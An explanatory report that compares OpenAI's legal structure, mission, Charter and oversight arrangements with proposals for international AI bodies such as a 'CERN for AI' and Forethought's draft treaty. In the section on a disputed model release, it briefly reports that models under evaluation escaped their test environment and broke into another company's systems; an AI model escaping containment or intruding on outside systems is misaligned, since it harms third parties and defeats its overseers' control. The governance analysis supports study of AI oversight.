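# International AI Institutions Compared with OpenAI: Mandate, Membership and Accountability

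## The two kinds of organisation being compared

Private companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems now sold to the public. One of them is OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, whose stated mission is to ensure that a future, much more general form of AI benefits everyone. Since at least the 2010s, researchers and policymakers have suggested another arrangement: an international AI body, through which several governments would develop such systems together. Their proposals go by many names, the best known being "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

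### From computing power to a working model

A frontier lab builds frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Its main input is computing power, supplied by many thousands of specialised chips running together in data centres. During training, the chips run a program that predicts text or other data, measures the error in each prediction, and adjusts a very large set of numbers to reduce the error in the next one. Later rounds reward the model for useful answers and completed tasks. The final numbers, called the model weights, are for practical purposes the model, because anyone with a copy and enough chips to run it can use it without asking the lab that trained it.

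Deployment is when a lab makes a model available to other people. The lab can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The lab can then refuse a customer, add a filter or switch the model off. If it publishes the weights instead, it loses these controls because it cannot recall the copies.

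Anyone who wants to govern a frontier lab therefore looks first at computing power and weights. Computing hardware is bulky and hard to hide. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a draft treaty, would require member countries to ask permission before any training run above 10^27 arithmetic operations. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need more than 30,000 years to reach that total, and 100,000 such chips would need about four months. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, pointed out that only a few countries host the chip supply chain and the cloud industry, and that oversight of data centres might reveal large training runs. They also cited estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At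 that rate a capability costs a hundredth as much after four years, so a fixed threshold would soon miss dangerous models. Forethought's draft treaty lets the new organisation change the threshold.

Weights pose the opposite problem, since a thief needs only one copy. Forethought proposes encrypting them, if that is technically feasible, and dividing the parts among the founding countries so that two-thirds of them must agree to unlock the weights. Leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. OpenAI makes such decisions itself. In November 2026, it disclosed in *People must remain in control of the future* that in September it had stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time while it worked on safety and security. It presented the pause as its own choice, made without knowing whether other labs were working to comparable standards.

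### Four legal forms

An organisation's legal form partly determines who holds these controls. The forms differ most in who founds the organisation, who may change its purpose and who can stop it.

| Form | Who founds it | Who may change its purpose | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Anyone who files a certificate with the state | Directors and shareholders | Shareholders, by replacing the directors; courts and regulators, if it breaks the law |
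| Nonprofit | Anyone who files a certificate; it has no shareholders | Its board, and its members if it has any, within limits that charity law sets | Its board; a state attorney general, through the courts |
| Public benefit corporation | Anyone who files a certificate that names a public benefit | Directors and shareholders | As for a company; larger shareholders can also sue over neglect of the required balance |
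| Intergovernmental organisation | States, by treaty | Member states, under the treaty's own amendment rule | Member states, by voting, withholding money or leaving; national courts seldom can |

Companies are easy to found in Delaware, where OpenAI and many other large American firms are incorporated. Under the state's *General Corporation Law*, a person living anywhere may form one, and the certificate need give no purpose narrower than "any lawful act or activity". The law also provides for corporations without stock, the form that nonprofits use. These may have voting members, but their acts are valid without any, so a nonprofit's board can have no electorate. State attorneys general, who supervise charitable assets, are the main outside check, and they had some influence in OpenAI's case. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, wrote that OpenAI decided to leave its nonprofit in control of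 the business after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) earns profits for shareholders, but its directors must consider other interests too. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, they must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI's business has been a PBC since October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a PBC as "required to advance its stated mission". The statute alone requires less, because a board balancing three interests may sometimes put the mission second. Directors owe no duty to the people the benefit is meant for. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares (or, in a listed company,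 $2 million worth if that is less) can sue over how directors balance these interests. The company must report on its public benefit every two years, but only to its shareholders. Any stricter duty must come from the company's own certificate or an agreement with a regulator.

Courts have barely tested the law on PBCs. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, describes a July 2026 ruling on a financing deal that would raise two investors' stake in a PBC from about 25% to nearly 85%. When directors of an ordinary Delaware company sell control, they must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. The court held that PBC directors selling control must still balance all three interests. It then dismissed the claims, because the law protects a PBC director whose decision is informed, disinterested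 and not wholly irrational. The plaintiffs had complained about the financial side of the deal, so it is still unclear how a court would treat a complaint that directors had neglected the public benefit.

Only states can create an intergovernmental organisation. In *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, Maas and Villalobos distinguish formal organisations with a founding document, such as the World Health Organization, from loose groupings such as the G7. A body that owned data centres and employed engineers would almost certainly need to be a formal organisation, as CERN is. According to Chatham House, the London policy institute, each CERN member state has one vote, and the founding convention gives the laboratory the privileges and immunities of an intergovernmental organisation. Chatham House sees this status, together with direct government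 funding, as protection against political pressure. Immunity also protects such an organisation from lawsuits in national courts, which can leave an injured outsider with nowhere to sue.

### Near-identical aims, different interpreters

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". Forethought's proposed organisation would exist to "develop advanced AI for the benefit of all humanity" while preventing destructive or destabilising uses. The wording is very similar, although OpenAI is a company and Forethought's organisation would be created by treaty. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares OpenAI's statements with those of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, finds their aspirations remarkably similar despite the companies' different legal structures, and argues that all three end up resolving tensions in favour of financial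 interest. If Lévesque is right, a different legal form may not be enough to prevent this. Forethought's organisation would face some of the same financial pressure, since its members would receive profits in proportion to their investment.

OpenAI and Forethought also define AGI differently. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while elsewhere OpenAI describes it as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". Forethought defines it as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AI had met this definition. AI could meet the Charter's definition years before it meets Forethought's. The difference matters because the draft treaty is an interim arrangement that members must replace within five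 years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first.

OpenAI's history shows how much the interpretation of a mission can change while its central phrase stays the same. In a 2016 application for tax exemption, which Lévesque quotes, the goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the yearly tax filings and found that in 2024 OpenAI cut the statement from several sentences to one, which no longer mentions safety. Gioino (2026) reported concern that the company would give safety less weight as it pursued profit. However, a line in a tax filing is weak evidence about conduct, and OpenAI still discusses safety at length in other documents.

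The change in its working principles matters more. In its Charter, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The wording does not exclude government-run projects, so an international AI body could in principle qualify, with OpenAI judging whether it did. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, kept the mission sentence but set out a different programme under it. He now emphasises getting general AI into as many hands as possible, and expects periods of collaboration with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts before OpenAI goes further. The new principles do not repeat the promise to stop competing, and Altman reserves the right to revise them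 but commits to being open about when and why. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, read the document as a sign that AGI concerns the company less than it once did.

Under Forethought's draft treaty, member governments would interpret the mission instead of a single company. The preamble sets the goal of "safe, secure and beneficial AGI" and defines each adjective. "Secure", for instance, means that even a state-level cyberattack could not steal the models. "Beneficial" is defined much more loosely and includes longer, happier and more flourishing lives. Member governments would settle what the definitions leave open by voting on the limits to the AI's built-in values, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights. The founding members would be nine rich countries, which Forethought itself calls unjust to most of the world's population.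 Like OpenAI, the proposed institution would be meant to benefit all of humanity without giving all of humanity a vote.

### Building, inspecting and assessing

People who call for an international AI institution often conflate three different jobs. An assessing body establishes what scientists know. The standard example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which tries to inform policy without prescribing it. Ho and colleagues cite an IPCC assessment written by 234 scientists from 66 states, who drew on 14,000 papers. Such a body needs experts and a research literature, but not its own chips. Ho and colleagues doubted that the literature on the risks of advanced AI was yet deep enough to support one.

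Inspection means checking what other organisations do. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An inspectorate needs states to grant it rights of entry, and it needs something to measure once inside. The IAEA took a long time to secure both. According to the Institute for Law & AI review, the agency began in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role in non-proliferation with the 1968 treaty and gained stronger verification powers only in 1997. Some critics cited in the review think that pace is too slow for AI, and others doubt that inspectors can safeguard software as they do uranium.

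A building body trains models itself. Like OpenAI, it has to buy chips, hire engineers, protect model weights and decide what to release, so it is the only one of these institutions that can be compared with OpenAI function by function. Some versions of a CERN for AI do not fully meet this description. The one that Chatham House examines would run its own data centres, but it would mostly study the safety of companies' models and would depend on those companies for access to the models and their training data.

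One organisation can also do more than one of these jobs. Forethought's proposed organisation would build AGI and decide who else may train large models, so it would regulate its own potential rivals. Several proposals go as far as exclusive development, in which only one organisation may lawfully build frontier models. Forethought regards at least a temporary monopoly as one of the main benefits of centralising development, because a developer with no close competitor is freer to slow down. It also lists concentration and abuse of power among the drawbacks.

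### Where the idea of an international builder came from

The idea of giving one international body a monopoly over a hazardous technology predates AI. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international Atomic Development Authority a monopoly over nuclear activities. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on it. Daniel Dewey later suggested a joint international project with a similar monopoly over hazardous AI development, but conceded that it might be politically intractable. Andrea Miotti's proposed Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would run the world's only advanced AI facility, while a global moratorium would stop everyone else from training AI systems with more than a set amount of computing power.

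A second group of proposals takes CERN as a model and favours openness. Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence wanted a CERN for AI in which data and knowledge flow freely, "for the benefit of all humans and our environment". LAION, an open-source AI network, asked for a publicly overseen facility with at least 100,000 advanced chips. These proposals are hard to combine with the first group, because free sharing would defeat the secrecy that a monopoly depends on.

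Most of these ideas were circulating by 2023, when Ho and colleagues published their survey. The eleven authors, who included Google DeepMind and OpenAI staff as well as university researchers, described four possible institutions: a scientific commission, a standards and monitoring organisation, a collaborative to widen access to AI, and a safety research project. Only the collaborative might build frontier models, and it could instead buy or commission them from existing labs. Ho and colleagues cited CERN and ITER, the international fusion project in France, as precedents for the safety project. The Institute for Law & AI review, also from 2023, counted 49 proposals for new institutions of all kinds and found few sustained critiques of international joint research.

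Further writing did not settle what an international organisation that builds AI should be for. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found numerous overlapping and competing descriptions of a CERN for AI and sorted them into five concepts. Forethought's note of January 2026 proposes a different model, Intelsat, through which governments jointly ran a network of communications satellites. The note is unusually detailed, specifying even vote shares and the location of data centres, but Forethought published it as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

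Such a body would differ from OpenAI more in its mandate, membership and accountability than in its stated aims. The mandate is what the founding document requires the organisation to do and forbids it from doing. A phrase like "benefit all of humanity" rules out almost nothing until someone attaches duties to it. Membership determines whose interpretation of those duties prevails, and it is tied to money wherever votes are allocated by investment, as they would be in Forethought's plan. Accountability determines who can correct or halt the organisation when its interpretation is wrong, and a company's shareholders, a state attorney general and a council of governments have very different powers to do so.

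## Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI consists of two main legal bodies. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit, so nobody owns it. OpenAI Group PBC is the business that trains the models and sells access to them, and it has shareholders. The Foundation's board appoints all of the PBC's directors, although the Foundation held only about 26% of the PBC's shares when this structure took effect in October 2025. A committee of the Foundation's board can also stop the release of a model. Both powers rest partly on promises that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware while they were deciding whether to object to the restructuring.

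### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015, as a non-stock corporation. With no shareholders to pay, it could promise to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that this phrase appeared in the tax filings for every year from 2016 to 2023. In a letter to employees published by OpenAI (2025), Altman recalled that the founders had not thought about products, or about needing hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

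In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit to help "scale our research and deployment efforts". Investors could earn a return, but it was capped. *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, an explainer from the AI news publication Transformer, puts the cap at 100 times the original stake, with any further profit going to the nonprofit. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explained the cap as a way to spread the benefits of AGI and to weaken the incentive to "capture value without bound" by deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

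The nonprofit also kept AGI out of the commercial arrangements. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft, the largest outside investor, had no rights to them.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A new public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the whole business, and the nonprofit would become a separate charity working on health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that it had to become a more conventional company to raise enough capital. According to Gioino, a recent investment of $6.6 billion would also turn into debt unless OpenAI restructured. Kathy Jennings, the Attorney General of Delaware, had opened a review that October. OpenAI gave up the separation in May 2025 after what the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*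 (2025) calls "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta.

The revised plan kept the nonprofit in control but still removed the cap on returns. In his letter, Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but no longer did "in a world of many great AGI companies". This addresses only half of the original case for the cap. If several companies share the profits from AGI, the investors in any one of them are less likely to collect an enormous sum that ought to go to the public. But the cap was also meant to reduce the incentive to release a dangerous model for profit, which competition does not weaken and may well strengthen.

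On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed the recapitalisation, which replaced capped claims on profit with ordinary shares. Taylor (2025) also justified the change in *Built to benefit everyone* by saying it would give the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", since its shares would gain value as the business grew.

### The mission and the Charter

Both bodies share the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, which OpenAI (2026) restated in its public policy agenda in June. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes the nonprofit's founding articles, which contrast this purpose with "the private gain of any person". Not For Private Gain is a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from advocacy organisations.

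OpenAI has chosen to pursue this mission by building AGI, but could fulfil it without doing so. In its Charter, OpenAI commits to trying to build safe AGI itself but "will also consider our mission fulfilled" if its work helps others to do so. Not For Private Gain (2026) criticises the company for sometimes describing the mission as building AGI. The distinction would matter to an international AI body, because OpenAI might have a reason to make way for a treaty organisation if its purpose is to make AGI go well, but not if its purpose is to build AGI.

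The Charter's promise to assist a safety-conscious rival close to AGI follows from the same idea. Not For Private Gain found that it was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, five months after Altman's new principles appeared. The agreement with California requires the PBC to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the PBC will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) quotes an attorney in Delaware's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

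The Charter's conditional promise that OpenAI will stand aside has little legal force. *Not For Private Gain* points out that the promise would bind OpenAI's public benefit corporation only if it were in the corporation's certificate of incorporation, which it is not. The Charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", and OpenAI can edit the text without giving California the 21 days' notice required for other major changes. An international body that believed it had met the Charter's conditions could not sue to make OpenAI stand aside, and would have to persuade OpenAI's directors or an attorney general. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI has more recently said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, but that statement comes from a policy essay and is no easier to enforce.

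### Ownership and control

The Foundation holds a special kind of share, Class N stock, which carries the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors. A large stake in the PBC therefore does not bring the influence over its board that it usually would.

| Holder | Share of the PBC in October 2025 | Power to appoint directors | Power to remove directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | About 26% | All of them, through Class N stock | Yes, by a vote of its own board |
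| Microsoft | About 27% | None | Only as part of a two-thirds shareholder vote |
| Employees, former employees and other investors | About 47% | None | Only as part of a two-thirds shareholder vote |

Microsoft owned slightly more of the company than the Foundation did but could not appoint any directors. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, pointed out that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board.

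Shareholders can push back by removing directors. Not For Private Gain reports that the PBC's certificate allows this by a two-thirds shareholder vote, but that shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining 74% of shares would have to be voted in favour, so the attempt would fail without Microsoft. If new share issues diluted the Foundation to 15%, the other shareholders would need only about 78% of their shares. Shareholders could therefore remove directors for putting the mission ahead of profit, but the Foundation would still choose the replacements.

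The Foundation gets mainly money from its ordinary shares. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more. It is disputed whether that was a fair price for the old claim on all profits above the cap. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Transformer cites, argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, since a PBC that succeeded in building AGI could be worth trillions.

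The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive further shares if the PBC's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Based on the October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, a tenfold rise implies a company worth some $5 trillion, before counting any new shares. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would serve the public better. This concern applies even to directors with no personal stake in OpenAI, because the Foundation's future budget depends on the value of the company it is supposed to restrain.

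Microsoft has access to OpenAI's technology but does not control the company. Under the terms announced in October 2025, it can use OpenAI's models until 2032, including any human-level system. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods last until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first. An independent panel must do the verifying. Before the recapitalisation, OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's access by declaring that it had built AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to commercialise AGI at all. The Foundation no longer has that option by right and would have to act through its power over directors or safety decisions.

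### The California agreement

In a *Memorandum of Understanding* dated 27 October 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to object to OpenAI's recapitalisation, on condition that what the company had told his office was accurate and complete. The agreement has no expiry date and ends only if both sides consent in writing.

Clause 2 secures the Foundation's control for as long as it holds the Class N stock. To prevent the PBC from getting around that control, Clause 7 requires the Foundation's written approval before the PBC changes its governance guidelines or its stated public benefit, sells itself or its material assets, or issues more Class N stock. The PBC also needs approval to create other shares that vote on directors, except for certain Class B shares, and to change its certificate or bylaws in a way that specifically harms the Class N holder. Without these rights,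 the Foundation could still appoint the PBC's directors, but the PBC could move its business to another company.

Clause 3 requires the PBC to have the same mission as the Foundation. The clause provides that the Foundation's existing mission will remain in place "as of the Recapitalization", which fixes the mission on that date but does not rule out a later change. Under clause 5, the Foundation's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries.

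The most unusual provision is clause 8, which requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation (PBC) balance several interests. If delaying a model by a month would cost $1 billion in sales, they could weigh that loss against the danger, but OpenAI's directors may not. The rule is in the public benefit article of the OpenAI PBC's certificate of incorporation, which the PBC cannot amend without the Foundation's approval.

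The clause's reach depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. It covers every decision of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and the PBC board's decisions on the same matters, but does not define the term further. Not For Private Gain regretted in 2025 that the clause does not expressly extend to lobbying, where commercial interests could also conflict with the mission. A year later the group was still asking OpenAI how it interpreted the term, and whether the SSC had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. A board that wanted to take money into account would have an incentive to classify a decision as commercial from the start.

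Clauses 9 to 11 cover the SSC, which belongs to the Foundation and oversees safety in developing and deploying models. The Foundation and the PBC must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions. The committee can demand further safeguards or halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Those thresholds come from the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how capable a model may be before it needs particular protections. The committee's detailed powers come from a board resolution of 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published.

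The SSC's chair must be a director of the Foundation but not of the PBC. The chair can attend all PBC board and committee meetings, and receives everything the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus any additional safety information they get. The person with the clearest duty to the mission can therefore observe the business but does not help run it. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, has been chair since before the recapitalisation.

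Other clauses cover the overseers' resources and independence. Clause 13 requires the PBC to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, models and research access it reasonably needs. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Clause 14 required that, within a year, a second director besides the SSC's chair serve only on the Foundation's board. Clause 15 requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent, but the PBC's board itself judges whether an outside relationship compromises a director's independence. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties.

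OpenAI must also keep the public and the state informed. Clause 17 requires a public report on progress toward the mission at least once a year, which is stricter than what Delaware law requires of PBCs. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet the Attorney General's office twice a year, and senior PBC executives must be available every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of California. An incomplete notice does not count as filed. The Attorney General may hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense.

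The agreement gives California 21 days' warning of the transaction but no explicit power to block it, so an attorney general who disapproved would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court. Three weeks is a short time to prepare a case about the ownership of one of the world's most valuable companies, although the attorney general might get an earlier hint at the regular meetings.

### What Delaware adds

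Jennings obtained nearly the same commitments in a separate Statement of No Objection, after hiring outside counsel and an independent financial adviser. She too must receive advance notice of significant changes in governance. The main difference is that she would keep her authority over OpenAI if it moved its headquarters out of California, because its nonprofit and its PBC are both Delaware corporations and Delaware law defines their directors' duties.

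Delaware's Attorney General also represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. In OpenAI's case, the Delaware Department of Justice identifies those beneficiaries as "all of humanity". An official elected by a state of about one million people can therefore go to court on behalf of the whole world, although most people have no say in choosing her or in what she asks for. This is probably the most important fact about OpenAI's structure for a government outside the United States. Its citizens are among the intended beneficiaries, but it can only get the two agreements enforced by persuading an American state official to act.

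### A model is ready and the committee objects

Suppose OpenAI has finished a new model. The internal group that applies the Preparedness Framework finds the safeguards sufficient, and management wants to release the model next week. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) thinks OpenAI cannot yet monitor the model well enough and asks for another month of work.

On paper, the SSC can require the extra work even if the thresholds permit release, and management would breach the contract between the two bodies by going ahead. OpenAI has published nothing about that contract, including whether it remains in place, but it had to give California a copy. Some evidence suggests that the power works. In May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Kolter testified that the SSC had formally requested a delay twice, that it had caused other delays by asking for more information,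 and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but noted that the public does not know which models were delayed or why. Two uncontested delays also do not show what would happen if management resisted.

Management could take its complaint to the PBC's board. Those directors may consider only the mission when they discuss the matter, and nothing in the agreement lets them overrule the SSC. An appeal to the Foundation's board is more promising, because the SSC is one of its committees. Boards normally choose their committees' members, and the agreement guarantees Kolter the chair only at the time of the recapitalisation. The Foundation must notify California before making any material change to the SSC's authority, but not before changing its members.

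According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board and the SSC in September 2026. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance", and it probably does make routine decisions faster. But the overlap would be decisive in a dispute over releasing a model, because the nine shared directors, including Altman, would have to restrain the company on the charity's behalf while also helping to run it.

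The rule about the chair offers limited protection. Christiano is the only other sitting director of the Foundation who already qualifies to replace Kolter. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, so the Foundation's board would be unlikely to choose him if it wanted a more lenient committee. But it could instead recruit somebody new or move a director off the PBC's board.

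If management ignored the SSC and released the model, the SSC would have no stated power to dismiss executives. The Foundation's board could replace the PBC's directors, and the new directors could then replace the chief executive. The nonprofit's board removed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within four days and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). Shareholders have no formal power over the SSC because they do not elect the Foundation's board. However, they could threaten to remove PBC directors, nine of whom would also vote on the SSC's future.

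If both boards sided with management, only an outsider could enforce the rules. California could take a dispute under its agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose jurisdiction OpenAI has accepted. Either attorney general could also argue that the Foundation's directors had breached their duty by siding with management for commercial reasons. Users, employees and foreign governments have no right to enforce the agreement, which applies only to its signatories. OpenAI also faces penalties under SB 53, California's AI safety law, if it breaks the safety framework it publishes under that law. Not For Private Gain describes that framework as narrower and weaker than the Preparedness Framework.

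If the SSC approved a dangerous model because its members had too little time or information, the failure would be harder to catch because there would be no dispute to notice. Not For Private Gain argues that attorneys general could in principle intervene there as well, but OpenAI does not have to notify them of each release. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the PBC. Models can also be dangerous before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The SSC's remit covers development, but its most clearly stated power is to halt a release, which would come too late in such a case.

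### How the Foundation could give up control

Under clause 2 of the California agreement, the Foundation's board decides whether to relinquish the Class N stock. If it did, the Foundation would lose its sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and its approval rights under clause 7, since both last only while it holds that stock. The PBC could then seek to amend its certificate without the Foundation's approval, including the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety matters. The SSC's contractual right to approve releases might survive, depending on terms that OpenAI has not published.

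The board could not lawfully do this just to please investors. Its directors would have to show that surrendering control served the mission, and an attorney general could challenge them in court. Giving up the stock is not listed among the events that require 21 days' notice, but a change of control is, and giving up the stock would almost certainly count as one. Pressure to surrender control is most foreseeable at a share listing, since new investors might pay more for a company whose board they could elect. Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had postponed its listing. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm publicly that the Foundation would keep its powers after a listing.

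## Deciding what an international AI body is for

OpenAI's mission does not specify when the company should delay a model or make way for another developer. Governments that found an international AI body can write a more precise mandate into its treaty. They need to settle the mandate early because most other choices depend on it. A body that studies the safety of other organisations' models needs only modest computing power, but it also needs those organisations to cooperate. A body that sells frontier models needs a budget closer to OpenAI's. If its members want it to be the world's only developer of such models, they must also find a way to stop others from building them.

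### One label, several purposes

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes four technical objectives that a CERN for AI could have. It could provide computing power for any large AI research project, train frontier models safely and for broadly shared benefit, apply AI to public goods such as clean energy and medical research, or concentrate on understanding and controlling AI systems. A body that trained frontier models would be doing the same work as OpenAI, while one that only provided computing power would leave that work to companies.

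RAND proposed comparing its five concepts of a CERN for AI using Porter's five forces, a model from business strategy. The economist Michael Porter devised it to explain why some industries are more profitable than others. The forces are rivalry among existing firms, the threat of new entrants, the threat of substitutes, and the bargaining power of suppliers and of customers. RAND's main conclusion is that the model can help assess which concept might deliver the most value and what its founders would have to coordinate.

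The model needs some adapting before it applies to a public body. For an institute that studied private models, the most important suppliers would be the labs, which could refuse access. A public lab that sold its own models would compete with every existing lab and with cheap substitutes, namely models with published weights. A legal monopoly on development would remove rivals and new entrants, but the few companies that make advanced chips would keep their leverage.

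### Studying safety without leading the field

Governments would probably accept a research mandate most readily, because it takes nothing away from their own companies. Chatham House cites supporters including the computer scientist Gary Marcus, who thinks a CERN-like body could take safety research further than any one firm or nation could, and Ian Hogarth, then chair of the UK's AI Safety Institute, who wants such research done in a controlled setting without a profit motive. The body's products would include tests of models' reliability, tools for auditing them and datasets for measuring bias. Companies may produce too few of these because their competitors benefit as well.

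In *Prioritizing International AI Research*, Frazier argues that research on AI risk should be the first step in a cycle in which regulators act on the researchers' recommendations and then fund further research into the questions that remain. Frazier concludes that an international body would be better suited to this research than a national or local one.

The main weakness is that a body with this mandate would probably never have the most capable models itself. Chatham House warns that the body would learn of problems late, might struggle to recruit, and could draw safety researchers away from the labs where they can watch risks develop. Thorough testing might also require a copy of a lab's model, which someone could steal. Some risks appear only once people use a model for a particular purpose, so laboratory tests would miss them.

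However good its research, an international research institute could only publish a warning about a model, and the developer would still decide whether to release it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a release, at least on paper. To do more than warn, the institute would need national laws that require companies to give it access and respond to its findings.

### A public laboratory that competes

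Some proposals would have governments build frontier models themselves. Public AI (2025) presents a plan by Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle for an "Airbus for AI", an international lab with public and private backing. The plan is meant for places such as Canada, Japan, South Korea and Europe, which spend billions on AI but have little influence at the frontier. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) also cites Airbus, and predicts that a partnership of "bridge powers" would find customers in industries that want reliable AI under their own control. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* also emphasises trustworthy systems, but proposes a European programme.

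These proposals are mostly about independence from American and Chinese suppliers. Airbus is a reasonable precedent for that, since European governments jointly created a manufacturer that became the largest in its industry. Airbus is weaker evidence that a public competitor would make AI safer, because aviation regulators certify aircraft regardless of who builds them, and frontier AI has no equivalent international system.

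A jointly owned lab could also be meant to end a rivalry. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that the two countries would do best to back the world's best AI lab together. Like an Airbus for AI, this lab would need to be at the frontier, but its success would depend on whether the two governments stopped racing each other. A lab of middle powers could achieve its own aims while that race continued.

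### Brundage's civilian project

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, proposes a project that begins as a partnership and gradually becomes the leading developer. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he defines its purpose as developing AI for global and civilian uses. He argues that everyone bears the risks of superhuman AI, so everyone should share in its benefits, and the developer should answer to humanity as a whole.

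The plan has four overlapping steps. Companies and countries would first design highly secure chips and data centres, aiming for the top level of RAND's scale for protecting model weights. Brundage puts security first because a partnership that pooled its most powerful technology too early would probably have it stolen. Next they would pool safety research, test one another's models for faults, and agree on how much risk to accept. The public would debate questions such as whether a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe is tolerable in return for the next advance. The partners would then combine computing power, engineers and trade secrets to take AI well beyond human intelligence. Finally, they would distribute the results, mostly through remote access and smaller versions of the models.

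Participants could join gradually. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Some commitments could be set to take effect only when enough others had signed. Brundage wants the United States to lead from the start and thinks the question of China's membership must be addressed soon. Smaller AI projects would stay outside, and private companies would continue to exist.

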